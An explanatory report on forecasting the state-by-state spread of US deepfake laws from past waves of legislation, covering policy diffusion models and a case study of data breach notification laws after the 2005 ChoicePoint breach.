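# Forecasting the spread of deepfake laws from past waves of state technology legislation

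## How a law spreads from state to state, and how its speed is measured

A deepfake is an image, recording or video, made or altered with AI, that realistically shows a person doing or saying something they did not. Most American law on deepfakes is state law. Since 2019, states have passed two main kinds of deepfake law. By July 2026, 48 states had laws on sexually explicit deepfakes, and 33 had passed laws on deepfakes of candidates and elections.

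Junk e-mail, stolen customer data and "revenge porn" each prompted one state to pass a law. Some states followed within a few years, and others never did. Political scientists call this diffusion: the spread of a policy from one government to others, where earlier adoptions may influence later ones. A wave is all the adoptions of one kind of law, from the first state to the last. If waves are similar enough, someone who sees three or four states pass a new kind of law can make a useful estimate of how many more will pass it, and when. Deepfake laws are a good test of this because most of the outcome is already known.

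### How a bill becomes law, and when

A state law begins as a bill that a legislator introduces. A committee then examines it, and many bills die at this stage. According to the California State Capitol Museum's *Life Cycle of a Bill*, only a fraction reach the floor for a vote. A bill that passes one chamber goes through the same process in the other (Nebraska has only one), and the two must agree on one text. The governor then signs the bill, vetoes it or takes no action. In some states, including California and Arkansas, a bill becomes law if the governor takes no action. Legislatures can override a veto with a two-thirds vote of both houses in Washington (Washington State Legislature, *How a bill becomes a law*) but with a simple majority in Arkansas (Arkansas Senate, *How a Bill Becomes a Law*).

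Adoption means enactment, and its date is the date of signature, though the law may take effect in a later year. Most California laws take effect on the January 1 after they pass, so a bill the governor signs in September 2024 counts as a 2024 adoption even if it takes effect in 2025.

Most legislatures sit for only part of the year. Forty-six hold a regular session every year, while those of Montana, Nevada, North Dakota and Texas meet only in odd-numbered years. According to the National Conference of State Legislatures' *2026 Legislative Session Calendar*, 38 of the 46 legislatures with a regular session that year had convened by the end of January, and 36 had adjourned by June 30. A bill that dies in April therefore usually has to wait until the following January, though in Texas the wait can be two years.

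Some annual sessions are also limited to certain topics. In 2017, Angela Andrews of NCSL counted seven states that restrict the second year of the legislature's two-year term to certain matters, mostly fiscal. NCSL's *Legislative Sessions*, an older reference chapter, lists Wyoming and New Mexico among them, but adds that the limits are often too broad or vague to have much effect. A governor can also call a special session, usually on a short list of topics. North Dakota has no regular session in 2026, but scheduled a special one for that September on kratom, a plant-based drug.

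Adoptions therefore come in yearly batches, somewhat bigger in odd years, and the calendar year is the natural unit for counting them. A wave with nine adoptions in 2025 and seven in 2026 has not necessarily slowed down. In the early 1960s, 31 legislatures met only every second year, all but three of them in odd years, so a law that took eight years to spread in that era may have had just four chances in most states. Four legislatures still meet every second year. Plural's bill-tracking page *HB 1408* (2025) records that North Dakota's Senate voted down annual sessions by 30 to 17.

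### Why states follow one another

Political scientists usually give four explanations for why laws spread from state to state: learning, competition, imitation and coercion (pressure from above). Shipan and Volden (2008) define all four in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* and try to tell them apart.

Learning means that lawmakers see how a policy turned out elsewhere and adopt it because it worked, whether by solving the problem or by helping its sponsors win re-election. Competition means that lawmakers act because a neighbor's policy puts their own state at a disadvantage. Andrew Karch's 2024 primer for the Center for the Study of Federalism gives the example of lotteries. Residents of states without one drove across the border to buy tickets, and their home states lost the revenue. Competition can also discourage lawmakers from passing a law, as when they fear that employers will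 move to a neighboring state because of a new environmental rule.

Imitation is easy to confuse with learning, but a legislature that imitates cares about who else has a policy rather than about the policy and its results. Smaller cities, for example, copy bigger ones because they want to look like them. States now often copy other states controlled by the same party. Karch's examples are Democratic states that follow each other on cannabis and gun rules, and Republican states that do so on voter identification and abortion.

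Congress can pressure states into adopting a law whether or not they admire the states that already have it. It got the states to raise their drinking ages by threatening to cut their highway money. A higher government can also stop a wave by forbidding lower ones to legislate, which is called preemption. State governments did this to cities on smoking, at the tobacco industry's urging, and Congress can do it to states.

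Shipan and Volden tested the four explanations on antismoking rules in the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000. They found decent evidence for all four, with the effect of imitation fading soonest, but only for cities and one subject. State data are harder to interpret because learning, competition and imitation all predict that a state becomes more likely to adopt a law once its neighbors have. Berry and Berry (1990) point out in *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations* that neighbors may also adopt at about the same time because they have similar politics and problems, without influencing each other.

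Sometimes a third party sends legislators in many states the same text. Karch describes how the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group, and its liberal counterpart, the State Innovation Exchange, distribute model bills nationwide. A footnote in Walker's *The Diffusion of Innovations among the American States* (1969) describes an older case, in which seventeen states copied an Arkansas statute on retail pricing word for word or nearly so. That statute was itself a model from a druggists' trade association.

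The reason a law spreads matters to forecasters because it affects how fast and how far the law will go. A law that spreads by imitation within one party should stall once most states that party controls have adopted it. A law that spreads by learning has to wait for results from the first states to adopt it. A federal threat can lead dozens of holdout states to adopt a law within a few years.

### The S-curve

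Jack Walker's article started the quantitative study of how laws spread from state to state. Walker counted a program as an innovation if it was new to the state adopting it, however old it was elsewhere, and scored the states on how early they adopted each of 88 programs. The score is the number of years between a state's adoption and the last state's, divided by the number of years between the first adoption and the last. If the first law came in 2000 and the last in 2020, a state that adopted in 2005 scores 15/20, or 0.75. A state's average score across programs is its general rating for innovativeness.

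Virginia Gray doubted that states have a general tendency to adopt new laws early or late. Her *Innovation in the States* (1973) ranked the states by order of adoption on each of twelve laws in education, welfare and civil rights, then compared the rankings pair by pair. Of the 66 correlations, only eleven reached 0.50, and sixteen were negative. States adopted civil rights laws in a fairly consistent order (an average correlation of 0.67), but the order varied widely for education laws (0.17). South Dakota, the slowest state overall, was among the first ten to adopt one of the laws. So a list of states that usually adopt early is a poor guide to which state will act next on a new subject.

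Gray's formula for the pace of a wave has proved more useful here than the rankings:

A(t) = A(t−1) + b · A(t−1) · (L − A(t−1))

A(t) is the number of states that have the law in year t. L is the ceiling, the number of states that will ever adopt it, which may be below 50 because some constitutions or political cultures rule a law out. The product A · (L − A) is the number of pairs of one state that has the law and one that could still adopt it. In each pair, the first state's example could lead the second to adopt the law, and b is the fraction of pairs that yield a new law in a year.

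Take L = 50, b = 0.01 and ten states with the law. There are 10 × 40 = 400 pairs, one in a hundred of them yields an adoption, and so next year there are 14 states. The year after, 14 × 36 = 504 pairs give about five more, for a total of about 19. Carry on and the totals run roughly 25, 31, 37, 42 and 45. The yearly gain climbs to about six near the halfway mark and then shrinks, because there are fewer and fewer states left to persuade. Plotted over time, that is the S-curve: slow, then fast, then slow. (Gray worked in proportions of states. In those units this b is 0.5, faster than any of Gray's twelve laws, which ranged from 0.05 to 0.38.)

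The formula treats every state as equally exposed to every other and has no term for the federal government. It cannot produce a first adopter, because it depends on pairs of adopters and non-adopters, and with no adopters there are no pairs. It also assumes that no state repeals the law after adopting it.

The model explained at least 93 percent of the variance for all twelve laws, but a running total is always close to the previous year's, so almost any model would fit it well. When Gray dropped the interaction between adopters and non-adopters, the fit got significantly worse for only six of the twelve. The model worked least well for welfare laws. Eighteen states passed mothers' pensions in 1913 alone, two years after the first law, and Gray attributes the rush largely to the Progressive movement, which was then strong in those states. For merit systems in state welfare departments, the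 estimated ceiling on adoption was 149 percent of all states, which is impossible. Gray also concedes that an S-shaped curve does not show that states influence each other, because many small independent causes would produce much the same curve.

### The hazard rate

The hazard rate is the chance that a state without the law adopts it in a given year. Berry and Berry brought the idea into the study of state policy from event history analysis, a method then more familiar in biology and other social sciences. The rate excludes states that already have the law, since they cannot adopt it again. Researchers normally start counting in the year the first state adopts the law, because before that nobody is seriously considering it.

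Gray's formula puts the number of new adoptions in a year at b · A · (L − A), where A is the number of states that already have the law and L − A is the number that could still adopt it. Dividing new adoptions by L − A gives the hazard rate, b · A, which is the chance that each state that could still adopt the law does so that year. With b = 0.01, the rate is 0.10 when ten states have the law, 0.14 when 14 do, and 0.19 when 19 do.

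The claim that adoptions influence one another means only that the hazard rises as more states adopt. If the hazard instead stayed at 0.10 no matter what other states did, ten adopters would become 14, then 17.6, then 20.8. The gain would shrink every year, and the adoption curve would not be S-shaped.

A ceiling below 50 complicates this. Suppose only 40 states are open to the law and b is still 0.01. With 35 adopters, each of the five remaining open states has a hazard of 0.35, so 1.75 adoptions are expected. An observer who cannot tell those five from the ten that will never adopt would calculate a rate of about 0.12 across all fifteen. After five more adoptions, the rate is zero. A wave near its ceiling therefore looks like one that is weakening, and it is hard to know which states are merely late.

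Berry and Berry's method gives each state a separate hazard that depends on factors such as its finances, elections and neighbors, which is more realistic than Gray's single rate. It is still subject to right-censoring, because some states have not adopted when observation ends and their adoption dates are unknown. The lottery study ended in 1986, when 27 states had adopted lotteries. Mallinson and Jansa (2025), in *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?*, note that the total had reached 44 by 2013. Treating the 23 states without lotteries in 1986 as refusals would therefore have been wrong for 17 of them.

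Right-censoring also distorts Walker's scores, which give a zero to every state that has not adopted yet. Boehmke and Skinner (2012), in *State Policy Innovativeness Revisited*, replace them with a measure close to an average hazard rate. They divide the number of policies a state adopted in a year by the number it could have adopted that other states already had. A state that adopts six of a hundred such policies scores 0.06.

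### Milestones, and three choices that move them

A young wave lacks the data needed to fit a formula. A simpler measure is the number of years a wave takes to reach 10, 25 and 45 states. Ten is a conventional mark in this literature (Gray treats the first ten adopters as the innovators), 25 is half the states, and 45 is nearly all of them.

The length of a wave can be counted from the first law or from take-off, the year in which adoptions begin to come in numbers. In Gray's data, the first merit system for welfare staff dates from 1883, only nine states had one when the Social Security Act passed in 1935, and all 48 had one by 1942. That wave lasted 59 years counted from the first law and seven counted from take-off. The longer figure is useful for estimating how long the other states may take to follow a lone pioneer, and the shorter one for estimating how long a rush will last once it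 has begun. Dating take-off requires some judgment, and nobody can be sure of it until a year or two afterward.

Measuring the spread of a law also requires deciding which laws count. A state may pass a new statute or amend an old one. For example, a state that already punishes the sharing of intimate images can cover deepfakes by amending its definition of "image". Walker's test, whether the program is new to the state, seems to admit both routes, but a tally of new acts will miss the amendments. Later states also rewrite what they borrow, as Karch stresses, so at some point a version differs too much from the original to count as the same law. Walker counted only what legislatures passed, while Boehmke and Skinner also count ballot measures that voters approved, arguing that these are just as new to the state and just as likely to influence others.

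The remaining choice is whether to count laws that a court has blocked or that have expired. Gray's data do not subtract such reversals, so Mississippi, South Carolina and Virginia still count as adopters of compulsory schooling laws even though all three revoked them at some point. This seems right for measuring spread, since a judge's ruling does not undo the legislature's vote, but it is plainly wrong for determining what people may lawfully do.

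A hypothetical wave shows how much these choices matter. The example starts Gray's formula with one state, keeps L = 50 and b = 0.01, and rounds to whole states.

| What one counts | Years to 10 states | Years to 25 | Years to 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every law, from the first one | 6 | 9 | 13 |
| Every law, from take-off in year 4, with five states in | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| New statutes only, if one state in five amends an old statute instead | 7 | 10 | never |
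| Laws in force only, if courts block three early ones | 7 | 10 | 15 |

Every row covers the same legislation in the same fifty states, and only the definition of adoption differs. Changing the definition barely moves the early milestones, because the adoption curve is steep there and leaving out a few states delays a milestone by only a year. The curve is nearly flat around the last milestone, so leaving out a handful of disputed laws can delay it by years or keep it from being reached. Two trackers may therefore disagree about whether or when the 45th state adopted a law while agreeing about almost everything else.

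### Forecasting from a reference class

Reference class forecasting predicts a new case from the outcomes of similar past ones. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed the approach in the 1970s to correct a common mistake. People who forecast from the details of a particular case tend to be too confident, because the details make a good story. In reference class forecasting, the forecaster picks a set of comparable cases, records how each one turned out, and uses the spread of outcomes as the starting forecast. The forecaster then adjusts it for the particulars of the new case.

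Suppose a new kind of law has reached ten states. Of five earlier waves, four took one, two, two and four years to go from 10 states to 25, and the fifth never got there. The median forecast is then two years, with roughly a one-in-five chance that the law never reaches 25 states. This method is crude and rests on only five cases, but it needs no theory of why legislators act. It also includes the chance of failure from the start, which forecasts based on the urgency of a new harm tend to leave out.

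The weak point is the choice of class, because forecasters can disagree about which past laws resemble the new one and can pick a class that gives the answer they want. Published research can also skew the choice. Mallinson and Jansa pass on a warning about "pro-innovation bias": scholars mostly study policies that many states adopted, because policies that few states adopted offer little to analyze. For example, only four states, all conservative, had joined the Health Care Compact when researchers counted in 2016. The compact was a plan for states to take over federal health money and authority after the Affordable Care Act. A class that leaves out such cases and holds only laws that reached 45 states would put the ceiling for any new law near 50.

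## How fast the average state law spreads, and what makes some faster

The easiest way to avoid hand-picking a reference class is to use a very large one. Boehmke, Brockway, Desmarais and colleagues (2020), in *SPID*, compiled the largest collection of state adoption dates, the State Policy Innovation and Diffusion database, which records the year each state adopted each of more than 700 policies, if it ever did. DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, turned it into something close to a general reference class for state laws. They extended many of the dates to 2020, added 53 laws that economists had studied in working papers, and dropped Alaska and Hawaii, whose records are patchy. They also dropped laws outside twenty common subjects, which left 602 laws.

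Many of the laws in SPID never made the news. Its largest single source, with 187 policies, is the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts nonpartisan statutes for every state to enact. Another 104 policies mostly concern professional certification, and 52 are compacts between states. None of SPID's twenty subject categories is technology, though identity theft laws are included under consumer protection. SPID is a broad reference class, but it contains few laws that closely resemble deepfake bills.

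The median law from SPID had reached 22 of the 48 remaining states by the end of the data, and the median law from the economists' papers had reached 26. Some of these laws are still spreading, so the final totals will be higher. Still, if all a forecaster knows about a new law is that some state has passed it, half the country is a better guess than all of it.

### The yearly rate, and why it is probably too high

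From the 1950s through the 1980s, a state without one of these laws had about a 3 percent chance of adopting it in a given year. From the 1990s on, the chance was about 5 percent. If the rate held steady, half the states without a law would adopt it within about 23 years at 3 percent and about 14 years at 5 percent.

DellaVigna and Kim round both figures to two decimals, so the rate could have risen by less than a third or more than doubled. Boehmke and Skinner's older estimate, based on 137 policies, points to the low end, with a yearly rate of 4.2 percent for 1912 to 1958 and 4.6 percent for 1959 to 2009. They also traced a larger set of policies back to 1804 and found that the rate rose by about a quarter of a percentage point every twenty years, though it doubled and then halved along the way. One in twenty a year is a fair figure for recent decades, but the size of the increase over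 earlier decades is much less certain.

Both pairs of researchers stop counting a law in the year of its last adoption, which raises the measured rate. Suppose one of the 48 states passes a law and one more state follows in each of the next ten years. The states without the law had 425 chances to adopt it (47 in the first year, 46 in the next, and so on down to 38) and did so ten times, a rate of 2.4 percent. If no state adopts it for another ten years, the 37 remaining states add 370 chances and the true rate falls to 1.3 percent, but a count that ends with the last adoption still gives 2.4 percent.

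DellaVigna and Kim's estimates also exclude laws that fewer than five states adopted, which again raises the average rate of spread. They exclude waves shorter than three years too, which lowers the rate because such waves can be very fast, but there are probably few of them.

The increase in speed is also uneven. DellaVigna and Kim counted how many states had each law by its tenth year. Their counts give these shares:

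| First law passed in | Laws | 10 states or fewer by year ten | 11 to 20 states | More than 20 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s to 1970s | 148 | 57% | 24% | 19% |
| 1980s and 1990s | 167 | 54% | 22% | 25% |
| 2000s and 2010s | 46 | 33% | 37% | 30% |

They conclude that the speed-up comes from laws that reach 11 to 20 states, and that the share passing 20 has not changed. The first claim is fairly safe, although the rise in the middle group just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). The second is weaker, because the share passing 20 states rose from 19 to 25 to 30 percent, but the last group has only 46 laws. Fourteen of them passed 20 states, compared with the eleven expected at the rate of the 1980s and 1990s, and a difference of three laws can't be distinguished from chance.

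Still, the clearest change is that fewer laws stop spreading before they reach ten states, and more stop between ten and twenty. A law that appeals to only one party would tend to stop in that range, and DellaVigna and Kim's other results suggest that party explains much of the change.

### Which states come next

To find out who adopts after whom, they fitted a model that, like Berry and Berry's, gives each state its own hazard. For a state that does not yet have a given law, the model is

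log(P / (1 − P)) = η + Π·X + Σ βₖ·pₖ

P is the chance that the state adopts the law this year. The left side is the logarithm of the odds (a 5 percent chance means odds of 5 to 95), which keeps P between zero and one whatever the terms on the right add up to. The first term, η, is a number for each law in each decade that reflects how readily states adopt that law. X contains facts about the state, such as its population, its income and the share of its people who live in cities, and the proportion of states that already have the law. Π contains the weights on those facts. Neither population nor income reliably predicts adoption.

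The last term measures whether states similar to a given state have adopted the law. Each k is one kind of similarity: distance, demography and economy, the Republican share of the presidential vote, or the party in control of state government. For distance, the model compares a state with its 15 nearest neighbors, about a third of the other 47. If 16 of those 47 states have the law and five of them are among the 15 nearest, about what chance would give, p is 0.01. If ten of them are, p is 0.998. The measure runs from −1, when far fewer similar states have adopted the law than chance would give, to +1, when far more have. The weight β gives the strength of the effect, and the weights are comparable because every p has the same scale.

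In the 1970s distance had the largest weight, at 0.36, compared with 0.12 for party control and 0.10 for vote share. In the 2010s party control had the largest weight, at 0.64, followed by vote share at 0.48, distance at 0.42 and demography at 0.20. The weight on party control applies only to states with a trifecta, where one party holds the governorship and both legislative chambers, so it does not link states with divided government to one another.

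A weight of 0.64 means that moving p from 0 to 1 multiplies the odds by about 1.9, which raises a 5 percent chance to roughly 9 percent. In the 1970s the same move would have raised a 3 percent chance to 3.4 percent. Few states face the average rate. The chance is close to 20 percent a year when party, vote share and distance all favor adoption, and about 1 percent when all three point the other way. These conversions are rough because 5 percent is an average over all states, not the chance for a state with every p at zero.

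DellaVigna and Kim illustrate the change by simulating a law that California introduces in 2000. With the 1990s weights, the law spreads through the West and to a few similar or like-minded states elsewhere, such as Florida. With the 2010s weights, it spreads to Oregon, Washington and the Northeast, and is less likely to reach Utah and Arizona.

DellaVigna and Kim tested whether states run by the same party pass similar laws because voters have sorted themselves and those states want the same things. When they added survey measures of what voters in each state want, along with migration between states, the weight on vote share fell from 0.41 to 0.29, but the weight on party control fell only from 0.58 to 0.55. This suggests that the pressure comes from party politicians more than from the public.

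The researchers stress that most of these results are correlations, but one of their tests comes closer to showing cause. It covers 118 occasions between 1990 and 2020 when a state went from divided government to a trifecta. Over the next four years, the new majority's annual chance of passing a law that leaned its way became about two percentage points higher than its chance of passing one that leaned against it, a large shift when the average is five percent. Laws with no partisan lean became no more likely to pass. Between 1950 and 1989, 141 such switches had no effect on either kind of law.

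Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, shows how strongly partisanship can affect adoption. Washington offered states money to set up the program from 1966. Twenty-six joined within a year and nearly all within four, with no sign that one party's states joined sooner. The Affordable Care Act later offered to pay the whole cost of expanding Medicaid until 2016, and 90 percent afterward. This time, states that voted more Republican were less likely to adopt the expansion. The states that stayed out had more people who stood to benefit than the states that joined.

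### Fast laws and slow ones

Police issue Amber Alerts, urgent public bulletins, when someone abducts a child. All 50 states adopted laws on them within six years, according to Karch's primer for the Center for the Study of Federalism, which is about as fast as state laws spread without federal compulsion. *Punctuated Equilibrium Theory and the Diffusion of Innovations* (Boushey 2012) dates the same wave from 1999 to 2006. Punctuated equilibrium theory holds that policy stays the same for long periods and then changes in bursts, because politicians can attend to only a few problems at once. A shocking crime draws every legislature's attention to the same problem, and if the remedy is cheap and obvious, they all adopt it.

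Boushey measured 81 laws with a formula that marketing researchers use to predict sales of new products. In the notation of Gray's formula, it is

new adoptions in a year = (a + b · A/L) · (L − A)

where A is the number of states with the law and L the ceiling. The term with b is contagion, as in Gray's version, except that it depends on the share of eventual adopters. The new term, a, is the chance that a state adopts because of something outside the circle of states, such as a federal mandate or a national scandal. It can produce a first adopter, which Gray's formula cannot. A large a gives a curve that rises steeply from the start and then flattens, while a large b gives a steep S.

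| Law | Years | a (outside pressure) | b (contagion) | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 81 laws | | 0.02 | 1.03 | 42 |
| Motorcycle helmets | 1967–85 | 0.31 | 0.96 | 53 |
| Amber Alerts | 1999–2006 | 0.00 | 3.01 | 48 |
| Charter schools | 1991–2004 | 0.02 | 0.63 | 39 |
| Restaurant smoking bans | 1981–2000 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 37 |

Congress had tied highway money to helmet laws, and the formula gives a high estimate of outside pressure for them. It also puts the maximum number of adopting states at 53, more than the 50 that exist, so its estimates are imprecise. The three laws in Boushey's set that came with a major federal grant or mandate had an average a (outside pressure) of 0.24, about twelve times the general average. Smoking bans spread slowly because a well-organized industry fought them and legislators felt little urgency.

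For Amber Alert laws, the outside-pressure term a is zero, which leaves contagion to account for all of the spread. This is surprising, because a national news story set off the wave. But as Gray conceded, an S-curve doesn't prove that states copied each other, and national attention that built up over a couple of years would produce the same steep curve.

Child welfare laws averaged 1.28 on contagion, smoking rules 0.35 and professional licensing 0.27. The groups are small (eight, three and five laws), and the differences are not statistically significant at conventional levels. The ordering is still plausible, because hardly anyone lobbies against protecting children, while a profession facing new licensing rules will lobby hard and the public will not notice.

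Political scientists usually sum up such differences using salience, which is how much attention a subject gets from the press and the public, and complexity, which is how much expertise it takes to write and run a law. Sean Nicholson-Crotty's *The Politics of Diffusion* (2009) sorted 57 laws into fast-spreading and slow-spreading and argued that salience speeds up a law's spread, because legislators want credit before the next election, but has less effect when the law is complex. The paper counted a law as complex if it dealt with energy, pollution, health care, taxes, trade or fiscal regulation. Technology is not on that list, so whether a privacy law counts as complex depends on the researcher classifying it.

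The sorting was flawed because it ignored states that never adopted a law. A law counted as fast if more than half its eventual adopters came in the first third of the period between the first adoption and the last. Bottle deposits qualify, even though only eleven states adopted them between 1971 and 2002, because nearly all of those acted early. Mallinson (2016), in *Building a Better Speed Trap*, replaced the fast and slow categories with a continuous score. For each of 172 laws, Mallinson estimated how long a typical state waits, counted states without the law as still waiting, and rescaled the result to run from 0 (slowest) to 1 (fastest). On this score, bottle deposits are the slowest. The fastest is old-age assistance, which all 48 states had within three years of the Social Security Act of 1935. Early voting is near the bottom. Hawaii and Idaho adopted it in 1970, no other state followed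 until the 1990s, and only 16 states had it when the data end. Scores rise steadily for laws introduced after 1965, which fits DellaVigna and Kim's higher yearly rate.

With a proper measure of speed, the effect of salience was less clear. Each extra percentage point of *New York Times* coverage for a subject went with a wait about 7 percent shorter. But when more people told Gallup that a subject was the country's most important problem, simple laws on it spread more slowly, the opposite of what Mallinson expected. For complex laws, public concern made no detectable difference. Federal financial incentives shortened the typical wait by about 40 percent. Mallinson also found that laws spread faster when they are bundled together. Four health insurance rules first appeared in 1990, and 19 of the 47 states that adopted any of them adopted all four in the same year.

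*Policy Diffusion Speed* (Menon and Mallinson 2022) used the SPID database to re-examine how salience and complexity affect the speed of diffusion. It found that complexity weakened the effect of salience, but the results differed substantially across the database's source collections. This makes it hard to choose an estimate for forecasting a new law, which belongs to none of those collections. The evidence is clearer within a single subject. *The Role of Policy Attributes in the Diffusion of Innovations* (Makse and Volden 2011) studied 27 criminal justice policies from 1973 to 2002 and found that the likelihood of adoption depends on a policy's complexity, its advantage over what it replaces and its fit with past practice.

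A forecaster can use these findings to rank laws by how fast they will spread, but not to predict when states will adopt them. A popular, inexpensive, simple law with no organized opponent should spread faster than average, and a law that an industry dislikes should spread more slowly. Federal money or a mandate can speed adoption more than any of these traits, though Medicaid expansion shows that money no longer guarantees rapid adoption.

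### Borrowed wording

A legislature needs less time and expertise to draft a law when it starts from someone else's text. About a third of SPID consists of uniform acts and interstate compacts, where every state works from a common draft. Advocates supply much of the rest. According to Karch's primer, the American Legislative Exchange Council helped spread various immigration laws and "Stand Your Ground" laws, which widen the right to use force in self-defense. Boushey gives the older example of child abuse reporting laws, which states adopted quickly and without any federal push after advocacy groups passed one model statute through their professional networks.

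A model bill speeds up a wave mainly at the beginning, because legislators in twenty states can introduce the same text in the same January, before any state has results to learn from. A model bill also makes early adoptions less useful for forecasting, since they may reflect one organization's campaign and its list of friendly sponsors. Once the campaign runs out of friendly states, the pace of the first two years is a poor guide to the next five.

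Researchers can look for copying with software that flags long runs of matching words in different bills. Fridolin Linder and colleagues proposed this as a general measure of policy similarity in *Text as Policy* (2020). A long match is good evidence of contact or a common source, which adoption dates cannot provide. It does not show which of two states copied the other, or whether both copied a lobbyist, and the method misses legislatures that take an idea but rewrite the text. DellaVigna and Kim suspect that copy-and-paste bills are one reason for the growing influence of party, but they could not test this because their data contain no statutory text.

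### Judging a wave before it is over

The findings so far come from waves that were mostly over. Someone forecasting a new law has only a handful of early adoptions to work with, and Mallinson and Jansa tested how reliable that early evidence is. They took all 83 laws in SPID that began to spread in 1964 or later and that at least 42 states had adopted. For each law, they estimated what was driving adoption from the early years alone, then re-estimated it each time they added another year with adoptions, until they reached the end of the data. For lotteries, the first run covered 1964 to 1973, when New Hampshire, New Jersey, Michigan, Massachusetts and Maryland had one. The second run added Maine, and the last ended in 2013.

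Every run used the same predictors, including the share of a state's neighbors that already had the law, how close its ideology was to that of earlier adopters, its income and population, and whether its government was divided. Mallinson and Jansa wanted to see how much the results changed with the date of the study, rather than find the best explanation for any one law.

The estimated effect of neighbors varied widely when fewer than about 20 states had adopted a law. Five of the early estimates were implausible, at around −100, whereas the estimate for lotteries settled near 3. After about 20 adoptions, the estimates leveled off and only occasionally changed sign.

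Statistical significance did not stabilize in the same way. Neighbors had a significant effect in at least one run for only 22 of the 83 laws. For lotteries, the effect became significant in the second run and stayed so. For tougher shoplifting penalties, it was significant only in the second run, and the p-value then rose above 0.9. For laws protecting victims of sex crimes in court, the effect was not significant with 30 adopters, became significant, lost significance at 40 and regained it by 48. The estimates for ideology were steadier, but their significance was just as erratic. For anti-hazing laws, ideology seemed to matter only when between 16 and 19 states had adopted them. A different statistical model gave much the same results.

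Chance would produce some of this. At the usual threshold, one run for each of 83 laws would turn up about four false positives, and each law had many runs. But Mallinson and Jansa also think the causes really change, because innovators, the cautious middle and the last holdouts act for different reasons. They cite medical marijuana laws as an example. A 2018 study found that these laws spread among states with similar ideology, but the pattern had disappeared when the study's two researchers updated their data for a 2024 book.

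The researchers are reluctant to name a minimum number of adopters, and their results do not support a firm one, but fewer than twenty is a useful warning sign. As reviewers, they have sometimes seen early studies with only 8 to 12 adoptions. At that stage a forecaster can say how many states have acted and how quickly, but should not put much weight on a theory of why.

Cure models, named after the patients in medical studies who never relapse, are statistical models that allow for states that will never adopt a law. They could be used to estimate a ceiling on adoptions, but Mallinson and Jansa expect them to be most useful once adoptions have plateaued, when the ceiling is already visible. A state that the model predicts will never adopt a law might also do so if party control changes at the next election.

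Their sample of 83 laws has the pro-innovation bias they warn of, since all the laws succeeded. Early estimates proved unreliable even for laws that nearly every state went on to adopt, and nobody ran the same test on laws that stalled at fifteen states. Boushey also included only laws with at least ten adopters, as did Boehmke and Skinner, and many earlier studies required twenty. A sample of laws that all reached ten states cannot show how often a law with three adopters gets to ten.

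Research on policy failure is growing slowly. In *Researchers in the Laboratories of Democracy*, Matthews and Boehmke (2026) reviewed 79 articles on state policy adoption that one journal published over 25 years, and found only a few about laws that states had abandoned or reversed. One, by Craig Volden, found that states drop laws that have failed elsewhere, especially in states with similar politics. Another found that reversals spread more slowly than the original laws.

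On most subjects, researchers hear about a law because several states have passed it, so they can easily miss one that a single state enacted and the rest ignored. The uniform acts in SPID may be the best available correction for this bias. The Uniform Law Commission publishes its drafts before any state has acted on them, so its list should include those that failed to spread.

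## Data breach notification laws, 2002 to 2018

A breach notification law requires an organization to tell people when someone has stolen or exposed their personal data. California passed the first in 2002. No other state passed one in 2003 or 2004, but 22 did in 2005. By the end of 2009, 45 states had one, and the last two, South Dakota and Alabama, passed theirs in 2018.

### California's law

A Democratic state senator introduced California's SB 1386 in February 2002, the governor signed it that September, and it took effect on July 1, 2003. According to *Data Security*, a report for Congress (Stevens 2006), the law required any business or state agency that held computerized personal information to notify any California resident if it knew or reasonably believed that an unauthorized person had acquired that resident's unencrypted data. The law defined personal information as a name combined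 with a Social Security number, a driver's license number, or a financial account or card number along with any code needed to use it.

The law set no fixed deadline but required notice in the "most expedient time possible and without unreasonable delay", by letter or e-mail. The police could ask for a delay during an investigation. If notice would cost more than $250,000 or go to more than 500,000 people, the organization could instead use e-mail, its website and the statewide media. Customers could sue a company that broke the law.

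The duty to notify depends on where the consumer lives, not on where the company is or where the breach happened. An Oregon retailer that loses Californians' records, for example, must notify those Californians (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011, *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*). A company with customers in every state therefore had to obey California's law, but that law did not require it to notify customers in the other 49.

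### The ChoicePoint breach

ChoicePoint, a data broker near Atlanta, sold personal records to businesses and government agencies. Thieves signed up as customers and used their accounts to access the records. In early 2005 the company notified 35,000 Californians of the theft, and on February 16 it announced that it was sending letters to another 110,000 people elsewhere, according to the Associated Press story *ChoicePoint Struck by ID Theft Crime Ring* (2005).

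Accounts differ on why ChoicePoint widened the notice. The company said Los Angeles investigators had told it that the fraud ring appeared to be national. Pew Charitable Trusts' *California Law on ID Theft Seen as Model* (2005) credits the attorneys general of 19 states, who had pressed the company to notify everyone. Both accounts may be true. Either way, Californians got letters because of a statute, while everyone else had to rely on pressure or goodwill. Joanne McNabb, who ran California's privacy office, said of the company, "They wouldn't necessarily have been telling anybody."

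California's law also affected ChoicePoint's national total of 145,000. The ACLU's *The ChoicePoint ID Theft Case* cites a securities filing in which the company admitted that it had counted only records accessed after July 1, 2003, the day the law took effect. The total later rose to more than 163,000, and ChoicePoint agreed to pay $15 million to settle federal charges.

The legislatures were in session when the news broke, and they moved quickly. By early April 2005, 26 states were considering notification bills. By May 19, six had enacted laws, most of them similar to California's, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Six States Enact Personal Information Security Breach Notification Laws* (2005). The firm's July 20 update added ten more states. Arkansas took 24 days from introducing its bill to signing it.

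ChoicePoint probably doesn't explain all of these laws. Connecticut's bill dates from January 21, weeks before the national announcement. However, the bill also covered credit freezes, and its breach clause may have been added later. Still, sixteen adoptions in about four months, after two years with none, are hard to explain any other way. Pam Greenberg of NCSL named the same cause in Roll Call's *What's a Data Breach?* (2015).

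### Counting the adoptions

Published totals for 2005 disagree by one. Stevens counted 22 states with laws by December, including California but not Pennsylvania, whose governor signed on December 22 (BizzBangBuzz, *Pennsylvania Latest to Adopt Data Security Breach Law*, 2006). Adding Pennsylvania makes 23 states, 22 of them new, which matches Greenberg's count for 2005. The 2006 count comes from Krasnow's *Enforcement Under State Security Breach Notification Laws* (2007), which names 34 states with laws and mentions Michigan separately. Michigan's law came at the turn of the year and appears below under 2007.

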